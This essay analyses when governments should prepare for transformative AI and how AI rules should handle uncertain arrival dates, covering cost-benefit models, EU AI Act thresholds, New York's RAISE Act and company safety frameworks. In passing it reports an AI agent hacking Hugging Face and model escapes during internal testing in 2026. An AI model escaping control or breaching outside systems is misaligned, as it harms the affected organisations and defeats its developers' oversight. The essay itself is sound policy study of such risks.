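The latest safe time to start preparing is the arrival date minus the time preparation takes. If preparation takes eight years and AI arrives in 2030, the work should have begun in 2022. If AI arrives in 2038, the work can begin in 2030, so a government that knew this in December 2026 could wait three years without any loss of safety.

Nobody knows the arrival date, though, and the rule gives a very different answer when applied to a range of dates. On Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038 for transformative AI, a government that started eight years of preparation in 2030 would have only an even chance of finishing in time. A government that would accept no more than a 10% chance of being late would have to finish by about March 2029, the date by which Ord gives AI a 10% chance of arriving, so it should have started in 2021. A later median therefore gives a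 cautious government no extra time unless the early end of the range also moves later.

Some parts of a single policy can also take much longer to prepare than others. A labour ministry can wait for job losses before it increases help for workers, but Sarma and colleagues point out that funding higher unemployment insurance, expanding retraining and creating benefits that people keep when they change jobs would take years of legislation and administration. The ministry therefore has to build most of its response before the employment figures change.

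### A rough test for acting early

The price of a measure matters as much as the date. A simple model, which applies Grace's reasoning about false alarms to the choice of when to start, shows why. It is only illustrative, and its units are arbitrary. Acting now makes sense if

p × r × D > C

where p is the chance that AI arrives before a delayed start would pay off, r is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, D is the size of the loss, and C is the extra cost of acting now instead of later.

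Suppose a government is deciding whether to take a quick measure now or leave it to the next president, and that having the measure in place before AGI arrives would prevent a tenth of a loss of 100. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029, so the government could put the expected benefit of acting now at 2.8. If a later forecast lowers that chance to 5%, the benefit falls to 0.5. A measure that costs 1 is then no longer worth taking now, since it requires a chance above 10%, but a measure that costs 0.3 requires only 3% and is still worth taking.

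A halt to large training runs, emergency powers over AI companies, and security so strict that it slows everyone's research all resemble the measure that costs 1. If transformative AI is twenty years away, these measures sacrifice a lot of useful work for protection that a government could have introduced much later.

Training officials to test AI systems is more like the measure that costs 0.3. A government that will eventually need testers pays little extra to hire them early, and C includes only that extra cost. Screening synthetic DNA orders may have an even lower C, because much of its benefit doesn't depend on AI.

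For slow measures, p must be defined more carefully, as the chance that AI arrives after an early start has paid off but before a delayed one has. If AI arrives before even an immediate start could pay off, starting now doesn't help. For a measure that takes P years and a delay of d years, p is therefore F(P + d) − F(P). Suppose a preparation would be ready in January 2033 if work began now and in January 2037 if it began four years later. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, the chance of AGI arriving between those dates was only 13%, mainly because it would probably have arrived already. A later forecast might put the chance at 30% by 2033 and 50% by 2037. That would raise p to 20%, so the case for starting this preparation now would be stronger even though AI was expected later.

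### Keeping options open

The model also treats the choice as now or later, with nothing to learn in between. Economists who study irreversible investments have long argued that this is a mistake. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, explains that a firm should generally want more than a slightly positive expected return before it commits money it can't get back, because waiting would let it see how things turn out. A small pilot can be worthwhile much sooner, since the firm learns from it and can still decline the larger investment.

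By the same logic, C should include the flexibility a government gives up. A permanent licensing system for AI would need a larger expected benefit than a two-year testing programme of the same price. If AI is likely to come later, the government has more time to learn from the programme before it must decide on licensing.

AI itself may also be irreversible, which supports the opposite conclusion. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that society can scale up but never scale back. People learn about its dangers both by using more of it and by waiting, since some side effects take years to show. Holding the technology back means giving up some of its benefits, but it preserves the chance to stop if people learn that the technology is harmful.

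Climate economists study a similar choice between acting now and waiting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be the best policy if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour early action. Later arrival would make AI more like the first case, but only if we learned something in the extra years. If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last almost until transformative AI arrives, a government that waits to learn more may learn very little.

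### How much preparation is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses a model with real figures and finds strong support for spending money on AI safety. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies assign to saving a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual output per head.

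Jones then multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of people's remaining lives, much as in the simple model. With cautious figures, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, and the best level of spending is at least about that share of GDP. In most of his simulations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, and the best level averages above 8%. The exceptions are mainly cases in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones places no value on future generations in these calculations.

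A later date makes little difference to the result. Jones's main case assumes that the danger comes in ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, his approximate formula gives spending of about 10% of GDP a year, compared with about 8% if the danger comes in 20 years. People would have fewer years of life left to protect by then, but the spending would also have longer to work.

Jones's model calls for caution because it spreads the spending evenly over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether a government with 20 years should begin in the first year or the tenth. Jones also has no measurements of how well the spending would work, and his simulations range from no effect to nearly eliminating whatever risk money can reduce.

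### The costs of preparing too soon

Many people defend early preparation by arguing that preparing too late would do much more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and the case against it in their review for RAND. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators may be in chaos, and countries with better plans may pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050 after preparations that began in the 2020s, the only apparent loss is that governments paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, all of which they could use in the meantime.

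The opposing argument is that preparation has larger drawbacks than it seems to. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones or to useful applications of AI. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups, so premature regulation may protect the firms it was supposed to restrain. Rules can also obstruct open-source developers and people who use today's AI for defence. Some of the losses can't be measured, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted.

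Both arguments can be right because they are largely about different measures. The first is about the cost of hiring experts and building laboratories, while the second is mostly about the drawbacks of restricting what companies may do. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend measures that would be useful across many possible futures, but this does not answer Clark's worry about "no regret" actions.

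Later arrival also increases the total of recurring costs. A testing laboratory costs roughly the same to build whenever transformative AI arrives, but a rule that costs start-ups a fixed amount each year costs them five times as much in total if it is in force for 20 years beforehand instead of four. This is a good reason to judge early rules by their annual cost.

The hardest objection in the RAND review is that a sufficiently terrible possibility can justify any amount of spending, and the simple model has this weakness. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, a 0.1% chance of early arrival is enough to justify the measure that costs 1, and anyone can defend a more expensive measure by assuming a larger loss.

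However, a large D raises the value of every measure that would reduce the danger, so each proposal still has to compete with the others for the same money. It also makes harmful measures worse. If a strict national rule drove AI research to a less careful country, r would be negative, and a larger D would count against the rule. Advocates therefore need evidence that their measure would reduce the danger, which an estimate of how bad extinction would be doesn't provide.

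### Whether early work goes out of date

A measure that would work in 2030 might be useless in 2040 because the technology has changed. Ord points out in his 2026 Forethought essay that there were no large language models nine years earlier. Detailed safety procedures for the best AI systems of early 2017 would have applied to machines that worked quite differently from today's.

Safety researchers constantly face this problem because they can only study systems that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast an AI company should proceed, includes a "transfer loss" for early safety research. Further development can reduce this loss and make the researchers more productive, which is a reason to do some of the work later. But postponing that work leaves the company unprotected against dangers that arise before it is done.

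General knowledge and working institutions should last longer than instructions for a particular type of model. Sarma and colleagues argue that experts who can evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international talks would stay useful even if a different kind of AI replaced today's. They don't test this claim, and an expert's skills go out of date too. Still, a laboratory with experienced staff can learn to test a new kind of system much sooner than a government that has to set up a laboratory first.

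Some policies could become harmful, not just outdated. Ord's example is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which may slow Chinese AI for a few years but also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035 it would have had 13 years to build one, and might be ahead. Ord says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls, but was concentrating on shorter timelines. A policy that helps if AI arrives in 2028 could therefore do harm if AI arrives in 2035, so the date should matter much more to its supporters than to someone who wants to train more safety testers.

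### What extra years make possible

In the same essay, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to influence anyone, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait at least another year for it to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within those five years at one in five, so even if its arrival would make the book worthless, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A 20% discount is usually not a good reason for an author to drop an idea that is twice as valuable as the alternative.

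Someone who expects AI sooner has to apply a much larger discount. The AI Futures Project's November estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35 to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a book begun now loses at least that share of its expected value, and more once we add the chance of AGI between 2028 and 2031. The book may still be worth writing, but only if it is far better than the author's quicker projects.

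Projects that build on their own success gain the most from extra time. Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity, in 2009, and seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined. When Allan Dafoe told Ord about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these successes, and many new organisations and academic fields never grow, but the examples show how much someone can lose by assuming there is no time to start.

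However, few people work directly on AI safety now, so one more researcher is likely to add more in 2026 than in 2035. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project will finish too late. Overall, he guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

The people and institutions that a plan depends on may also change. By 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, in 2028 and 2032. Ord also suggests that by then the end of an investment bubble might have bankrupted today's leading AI companies, and China might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips. The nine years before he wrote included a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, so he has some reason to expect surprises on this scale.

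Ord therefore thinks that people who take late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and should spend less time following which company is ahead. But a lobbyist who ignored today's leaders would do badly if AI arrived in 2028.

### The human cost of delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that extra years have a downside as well as the safety benefits discussed so far. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

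In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that building it now would kill everybody, life expectancy rises when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

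When safety research can reduce the risk, waiting may be better than building at once. This table shows the optimal delay in the version of Bostrom's model that values all years of life equally.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
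| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If research lowers the risk slowly, launching immediately is often better, because waiting would achieve little before more people died. If research lowers the risk quickly, a fairly short wait is better. The longest waits are warranted when research moves at an intermediate pace and the starting risk is high.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before AGI exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, so he assumes a few months of very rapid safety progress followed by a year of slower progress. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

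On this view, late arrival is undesirable. In one version of the model, AGI is due in ten years, the initial risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until then. If society could choose how fast to develop AGI, the best plan would be to develop it at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Most people who work on AI safety, however, would be relieved to have the full ten years.

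An early pause might also make a later one harder to get. Bostrom worries that the public would decide the first had been pointless and refuse a second when it mattered. Computing power might also keep growing during a pause, causing AI to advance explosively when development resumed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also notes that a company that waits has more computing power when it resumes, so it may not return to the path it would otherwise have followed.

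In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care about their descendants and the survival of humanity, and would refuse to risk everyone's life for a chance of living for centuries. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

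In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth and had wanted to work out what it implied. He also wrote in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. I think this implication should make anyone doubt the moral premise, however careful the arithmetic.

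Readers who do give weight to future generations can draw the opposite conclusion from work Bostrom published in 2003. He showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely, because so many more people might live later. The recommendation to hurry also depends on his assumption that safety work before AGI proceeds at a steady 5 or 10% a year. If it grows as Ord's examples did, with each researcher training others, rushing through those years would lose much more safety progress than his model predicts.

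Even under Bostrom's assumptions, the deaths count only against measures that delay AI. They greatly increase C for a long moratorium but don't change it for screening DNA orders or training safety testers. Like Bostrom, Jones counts only people alive today, yet he still finds that large spending on safety is usually worthwhile.

### Evidence that would help

Better forecasts would improve the estimate of p, but the other quantities are easier to study. Researchers could test safety techniques developed for 2022 models on each later generation. If most stopped working within two or three years, that would favour postponing detailed technical work when AI is far off. If most still worked, early research would deserve more funding even if forecasts put AI far off.

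Governments could also record how long preparations take, from the first proposal to the day a testing laboratory or security system works, because the lead-time rule depends on an accurate figure. If preparations expected to take eight years took only four, the latest safe start would be four years later, just as it would be if AI arrived four years later. Economists could test the claim about incumbents by comparing the share of revenue that small and large AI companies spend on complying with the same rule.

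We can also check whether waiting teaches us anything. If forecasters' ranges for when transformative AI will arrive get steadily narrower each year, a government has a reason to delay commitments it can't undo. The past year is not encouraging, since experts moved their predictions later and then earlier again within months.

None of these measurements would settle the dispute between Bostrom and Haggstrom. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about a ten-year delay if one counts only the people who would die during it and the other also counts everyone who might live afterwards.

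## Whether AI rules should depend on expected arrival dates

Lawmakers must write rules while people still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, but they can choose how much each rule depends on the arrival date. Suppose a legislature expects it in 2032 and wants the leading companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft before then. It could start the rules on a fixed date, such as January 2030. It could apply them to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, or to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. It could also put off deciding what to require of companies and first hire permanent staff who can examine AI models.

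Each design would fail differently if the forecast were wrong. The table shows what might happen if transformative AI arrived five years earlier or ten years later than the legislature expected.

| Design | AI arrives in 2027 | AI arrives in 2042 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date of January 2030 | The rules start about three years too late | Companies comply for 12 years before the danger appears |
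| Computing threshold | The rules cover a model that took a huge training run, but may miss an efficient one | Ordinary models pass the threshold unless someone raises it |
| Ability threshold | The rules apply once tests detect the ability, perhaps too late for companies to comply | Companies pay for testing and little else in the meantime |
| Permanent testing staff | Inexperienced staff can examine models but may have no power to stop them | The staff are experienced, if they have kept their budget |

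Real laws mix these designs. The European Union's AI Act has starting dates, a computing threshold and a permanent office, so its short history offers some evidence about all three.

### The EU's starting dates

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations begin in stages. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, from August 2025. Most of the rules for "high-risk" AI, covering systems in sensitive areas such as biometrics, were due on 2 August 2026. Similar rules for AI used as a safety component in regulated products were due a year later.

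These dates were meant to give companies and regulators time to prepare and had nothing to do with forecasts of AGI, but they still show how hard it is to keep to a schedule. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. Europe's standards bodies missed it, and then missed an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

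In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that companies would have had six or twelve months to comply, depending on the type of system, once the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were available. If the standards never came, the rules would have started anyway, in December 2027 and August 2028. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted this link because its members needed standards and guidance before they could comply. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, preferred fixed dates. The Commission could also have started the rules early, so businesses would have faced what CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called a "moving target".

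The European Parliament and national governments rejected the conditional start, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead fixes the start at the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

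Companies gained certainty, but the EU gave up the chance to apply the rules earlier if the standards are ready early. The delay also rewarded companies that had gambled on a postponement over those that had paid to be ready for August 2026, which may make both less inclined to prepare for December 2027.

The rules for the most advanced models kept to their schedule. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. Had the hack happened a year earlier, the companies would only just have acquired their legal duties, and the Commission could not have enforced them. The legislators who chose the date in 2024 could not have foreseen the hack, so the timing was lucky.

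### Counting computation

Before a training run begins, a developer can estimate how much computation it will need. A rule based on computation can therefore apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, and it doesn't require a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties.

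California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. New York's original bill also required a training cost above $100 million, but the final version copies California's two tiers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Every developer above the computing threshold has some duties. Those that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

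A fixed computation threshold goes out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI that the computation used to train the most advanced models grows four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounts to 17 to 20 months of growth.

In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already described how France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was among the experts who supported a revision.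 The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, so Parliament is not responsible for the delay.

If transformative AI comes ten years late, a computation threshold written for today's most powerful models will be much more outdated and would cover models that had become commonplace. Even if growth slowed to a doubling each year, the largest training runs would by then use about a thousand times as much computation as they do now.

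If transformative AI arrives early, the rules could have the opposite weakness and miss capable models, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount required falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that first needs 10²⁶ operations would need about 4 × 10²³ five years later, far below both thresholds. The developer might also be a small company with too little revenue to meet the American test. Raising the computation threshold to exempt ordinary models would exempt even more of these efficient ones.

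The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission place a model below the threshold in the strictest category if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already there. The Commission can do this after an alert from a panel of scientists, for instance. The threshold therefore creates a presumption that officials can override when they know what a model can do.

Some proposals would limit computation to restrict AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and dangerous research, while people keep the AI applications they already have. Restricting research would help prevent developers from using more efficient methods to get around the limits on training. The agreement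 would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks, so it needs no forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, but governments might never agree that this condition had been met.

### Matching the policy to the evidence

Governments can use different designs for different purposes. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for, such as a crisis over Taiwan. Planners disagree about how likely such events are, but they prepare responses anyway.

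The review divides policies by how much they depend on the date. Robust policies, such as building up the expertise to evaluate AI systems, are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only if it arrives early, or only if it arrives late. Aggressive near-term safety requirements assume early arrival. A labour ministry that waits to see what happens to jobs is assuming late arrival, though its officials may think of waiting as neutral. Sarma and colleagues want officials who adopt timeline-contingent policies to state the assumption openly and reconsider it as evidence comes in.

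They then recommend basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, because a dangerous model is a concern even before anyone sells it. Officials therefore need access to the most advanced models before release, and enough expertise to test them. How much a new ability matters also depends on practical obstacles to using it, such as how well defenders can respond.

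Under this approach, forecasts don't determine when a safeguard applies, but they still determine how quickly a government should prepare to apply it. Sarma and colleagues think security policy should assume the earliest plausible arrival, since they expect being caught unprepared to be much worse than building testing facilities too soon.

Support for innovation should not depend on any expected arrival date. It takes years to train researchers, build computing facilities and develop mature research programmes, so starting and stopping them whenever forecasts change is wasteful.

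Governments can base labour policy on observed job losses, wages and productivity if disruption unfolds over years. But unemployment insurance and retraining take years to expand, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will leave workers unprotected when they most need help. If AI suddenly automates a wide range of office work, even a well-prepared retraining programme could fail, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

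### After a model crosses a threshold

AI companies already have ability thresholds of their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. This approach looks ideal when nobody knows when those abilities will arrive, because the safeguards come five years early if the abilities do, and if the abilities come ten years late, companies don't have to pay for the safeguards until then.

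Sarma and colleagues doubt that such "trip wires" should trigger automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional examinations, beaten benchmarks that were expected to stay difficult for years and gained users very rapidly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and when AI reaches one, people argue about what it means. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. Sarma and colleagues would rather track a set of indicators and keep reassessing.

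In early 2026 the review listed FrontierMath, one of those indicators, among the tests on which the best models were still well below experts. By September, according to Todd, AI was scoring 94%. If a legislature had tied emergency security rules to FrontierMath, the rules would have taken effect within months because AI had become good at mathematics, whether or not it had become more dangerous.

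The review's summary is more favourable to triggers and recommends concrete ones, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. These are meant to prompt a reassessment, which is compatible with the doubts about automatic responses, but the review hardly explains how the two fit together. Language models wrote most of its first draft under the researchers' direction, which may be why the explanation is so thin.

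Past milestones are also weaker evidence than they seem. No law attached a consequence to AI passing a bar exam, so the lack of a response doesn't show what would have happened under such a law. Company frameworks are a better test. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and its use in making weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. The trigger changed what the company did even though the evidence was disputable. But Anthropic was judging its own model, and a company under more commercial pressure could have decided that the same evidence didn't require the protections.

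Tests can also be late to detect what a model can do. A model may fail a test until someone finds a better way to prompt it, as happened when people got models to add large numbers by having them work step by step. The escapes of summer 2026 happened during internal testing, so a model can do harm before its developer has finished testing what it can do.

An ability threshold doesn't remove the need for lead time. Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of a certain length, and the necessary protections take two years to build. In 2025, the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, which gives 5.4 doublings in two years. The threshold would have to be set at about one forty-third of the dangerous length to leave enough time. At the older pace of one doubling every 210 days, one eleventh would be enough. Whoever sets the threshold therefore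 still needs to forecast the pace of progress, but only over a couple of years, so people can check the forecast much sooner than a predicted date for AGI. If AI speeds up its own development, there will be less warning time than planned.

The companies can also change their frameworks. New York's law makes this harder to do quietly, since large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026). But the company still chooses the threshold, so the state may end up enforcing a standard that the company wrote to suit itself.

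### People who can test a model

The other designs all need permanent testing staff, because a threshold is of little use unless someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models, has strong formal powers. According to the European Commission (2026), it can demand access to a model, require a company to reduce the risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn. In practice, it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Stan reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began.

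If transformative AI arrived in 2027, 36 people would struggle to keep up with several companies at once. The European Parliament and Council seem to have recognized the problem, because in the regulation they adopted in July they urge the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

Keeping such a team for an extra decade would be fairly cheap. Thirty-six staff would cost about €72 million, assuming €200,000 per person a year. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that changing the timetable for the high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. A government unsure of the date can therefore more easily afford to hire testers early than to impose detailed rules early. The bigger danger in a long wait is that the testers lose their budget or leave for better-paying companies.

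New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An office like this can adjust the details when AI develops faster or slower than legislators expected, without waiting for another bill. But officials may not use such a power, as with the EU's computing threshold, which they can revise but have not.

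Testers also need access to models that companies use only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. If so, the AI Office could examine a model at the stage when last summer's escapes took place. Otherwise, the EU's rules have a large gap at that stage, which is where Sarma and colleagues think security policy should begin.

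Outside testers would reduce the problem of developers judging themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that in September 2026 Amodei called for third-party evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin points out that Europe had already made much of this law in August 2025. The evaluators' independence will depend on who pays them and whether a company can refuse them access after an unwelcome result.

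### A plan that runs to 2040

The forecasters best known for predicting early AGI have proposed a policy that would have to last well past their predicted dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announces the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As of April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's was about mid-2033, so most of the delay would come after both dates. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

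Rodriguez and Cox explain that under the plan each country would regulate its own companies, with checks to reassure the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes licensed data centres and auditors, and says the verification technology is one to two years away.

This would be a slowdown only compared with what the team otherwise expects. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A government following Plan A would therefore need a new system to support people without jobs long before superintelligence arrived. By RAND's reasoning, it should start building that system almost immediately.

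The reason to begin Plan A soon is that superintelligence may be close, but once the agreement is working, governments control the pace and the arrival date depends on policy. If superintelligence was never going to arrive before 2040, governments would have paid for a decade of inspections and lost some useful research for little delay. Arrival in 2027 would be worse for the plan. When Plan A came out in July 2026, verification was one to two years away, which means it would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, it might arrive before anyone can check compliance.

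One reader of the announcement thought Plan A assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence and as inseparable from rivalry with China. Politicians who saw it that way might prefer to take over the AI companies, which the reader thought they could do under existing law. A takeover would give one government control of the technology, whereas Plan A is supposed to spread that power widely.

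### Keeping support after the alarm fades

Even a rule that doesn't mention dates can depend on them. Lawmakers who vote for strict security requirements because they expect AGI in two years may want to repeal them in the third year if AGI hasn't arrived. Any rule that has to last until 2040 must therefore survive periods when people stop worrying.

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. By March 2026, amendments had cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reason is unclear. AI timelines had lengthened in the meantime, but Governor Kathy Hochul's objection was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The federal government was also hostile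 to state rules. President Trump's order of December 2025 told agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

While they are worried, legislators could pass a rule that takes effect only once AI reaches a stated ability. Companies would have little reason to fight a law that costs them almost nothing for now, and it would remain in force unless a later legislature repealed it. But the law might be badly out of date by the time it applied.

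Regular reviews would help with that. The AI Act requires the EU to keep its list of banned practices under review, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission could have revised the computing threshold on its own but did not. The harm from fake sexual images was obvious to the public, whereas mostly specialists worry about an outdated threshold. A review clause for technical rules should therefore set a deadline and require officials to publish a decision, even if they decide to change nothing.

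Expiry dates go further, since a rule lapses unless legislators renew it. This limits how long an unneeded rule stays in force if AI comes late, but it also gives opponents repeated chances to end the rule. A law passed in 2027 with a five-year limit would need renewing in 2032 and 2037 to be in force in 2040. If each vote had an 80% chance of success, the law would have a 64% chance of surviving both. That risk may be acceptable for limits on training or very strict security, which would be expensive to keep for decades without need. An expiry date makes much less sense for a testing office, which becomes more useful as its staff gain experience.

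### Evidence for choosing a design

Regulators could check computing thresholds by comparing the computation used to train each model with its results on tests of dangerous abilities. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies have stopped disclosing the computation behind their most advanced closed models, but the AI Office can request it. If dangerous abilities kept appearing in models below the threshold, the case for basing rules on ability instead would be much stronger.

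Ability thresholds need a different check. Testers could retest models that are one or two years old, using the best current prompts and tools, to see what the original tests missed. If they found little, a government could set its triggers fairly close to the dangerous level. If they often found serious abilities that nobody noticed at release, ability thresholds would need a wide margin, and a computing threshold, though crude, would be a useful backup.

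The strongest argument for a calendar date is that businesses can plan around it. The EU will test that argument in December 2027, and a second postponement would suggest that a fixed date offers less certainty than its supporters claim. Enforcing an ability threshold depends on how quickly testing offices can evaluate a model after requesting it. An office that takes six months can't enforce the threshold if companies replace their models every three months.

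It would also help to know what companies do when a model approaches one of their own thresholds. From January 2027, large developers covered by New York's law will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents. Researchers could then compare successive versions of each framework to see whether companies tend to strengthen their safeguards as their models improve or raise the thresholds so that the models stay below them.
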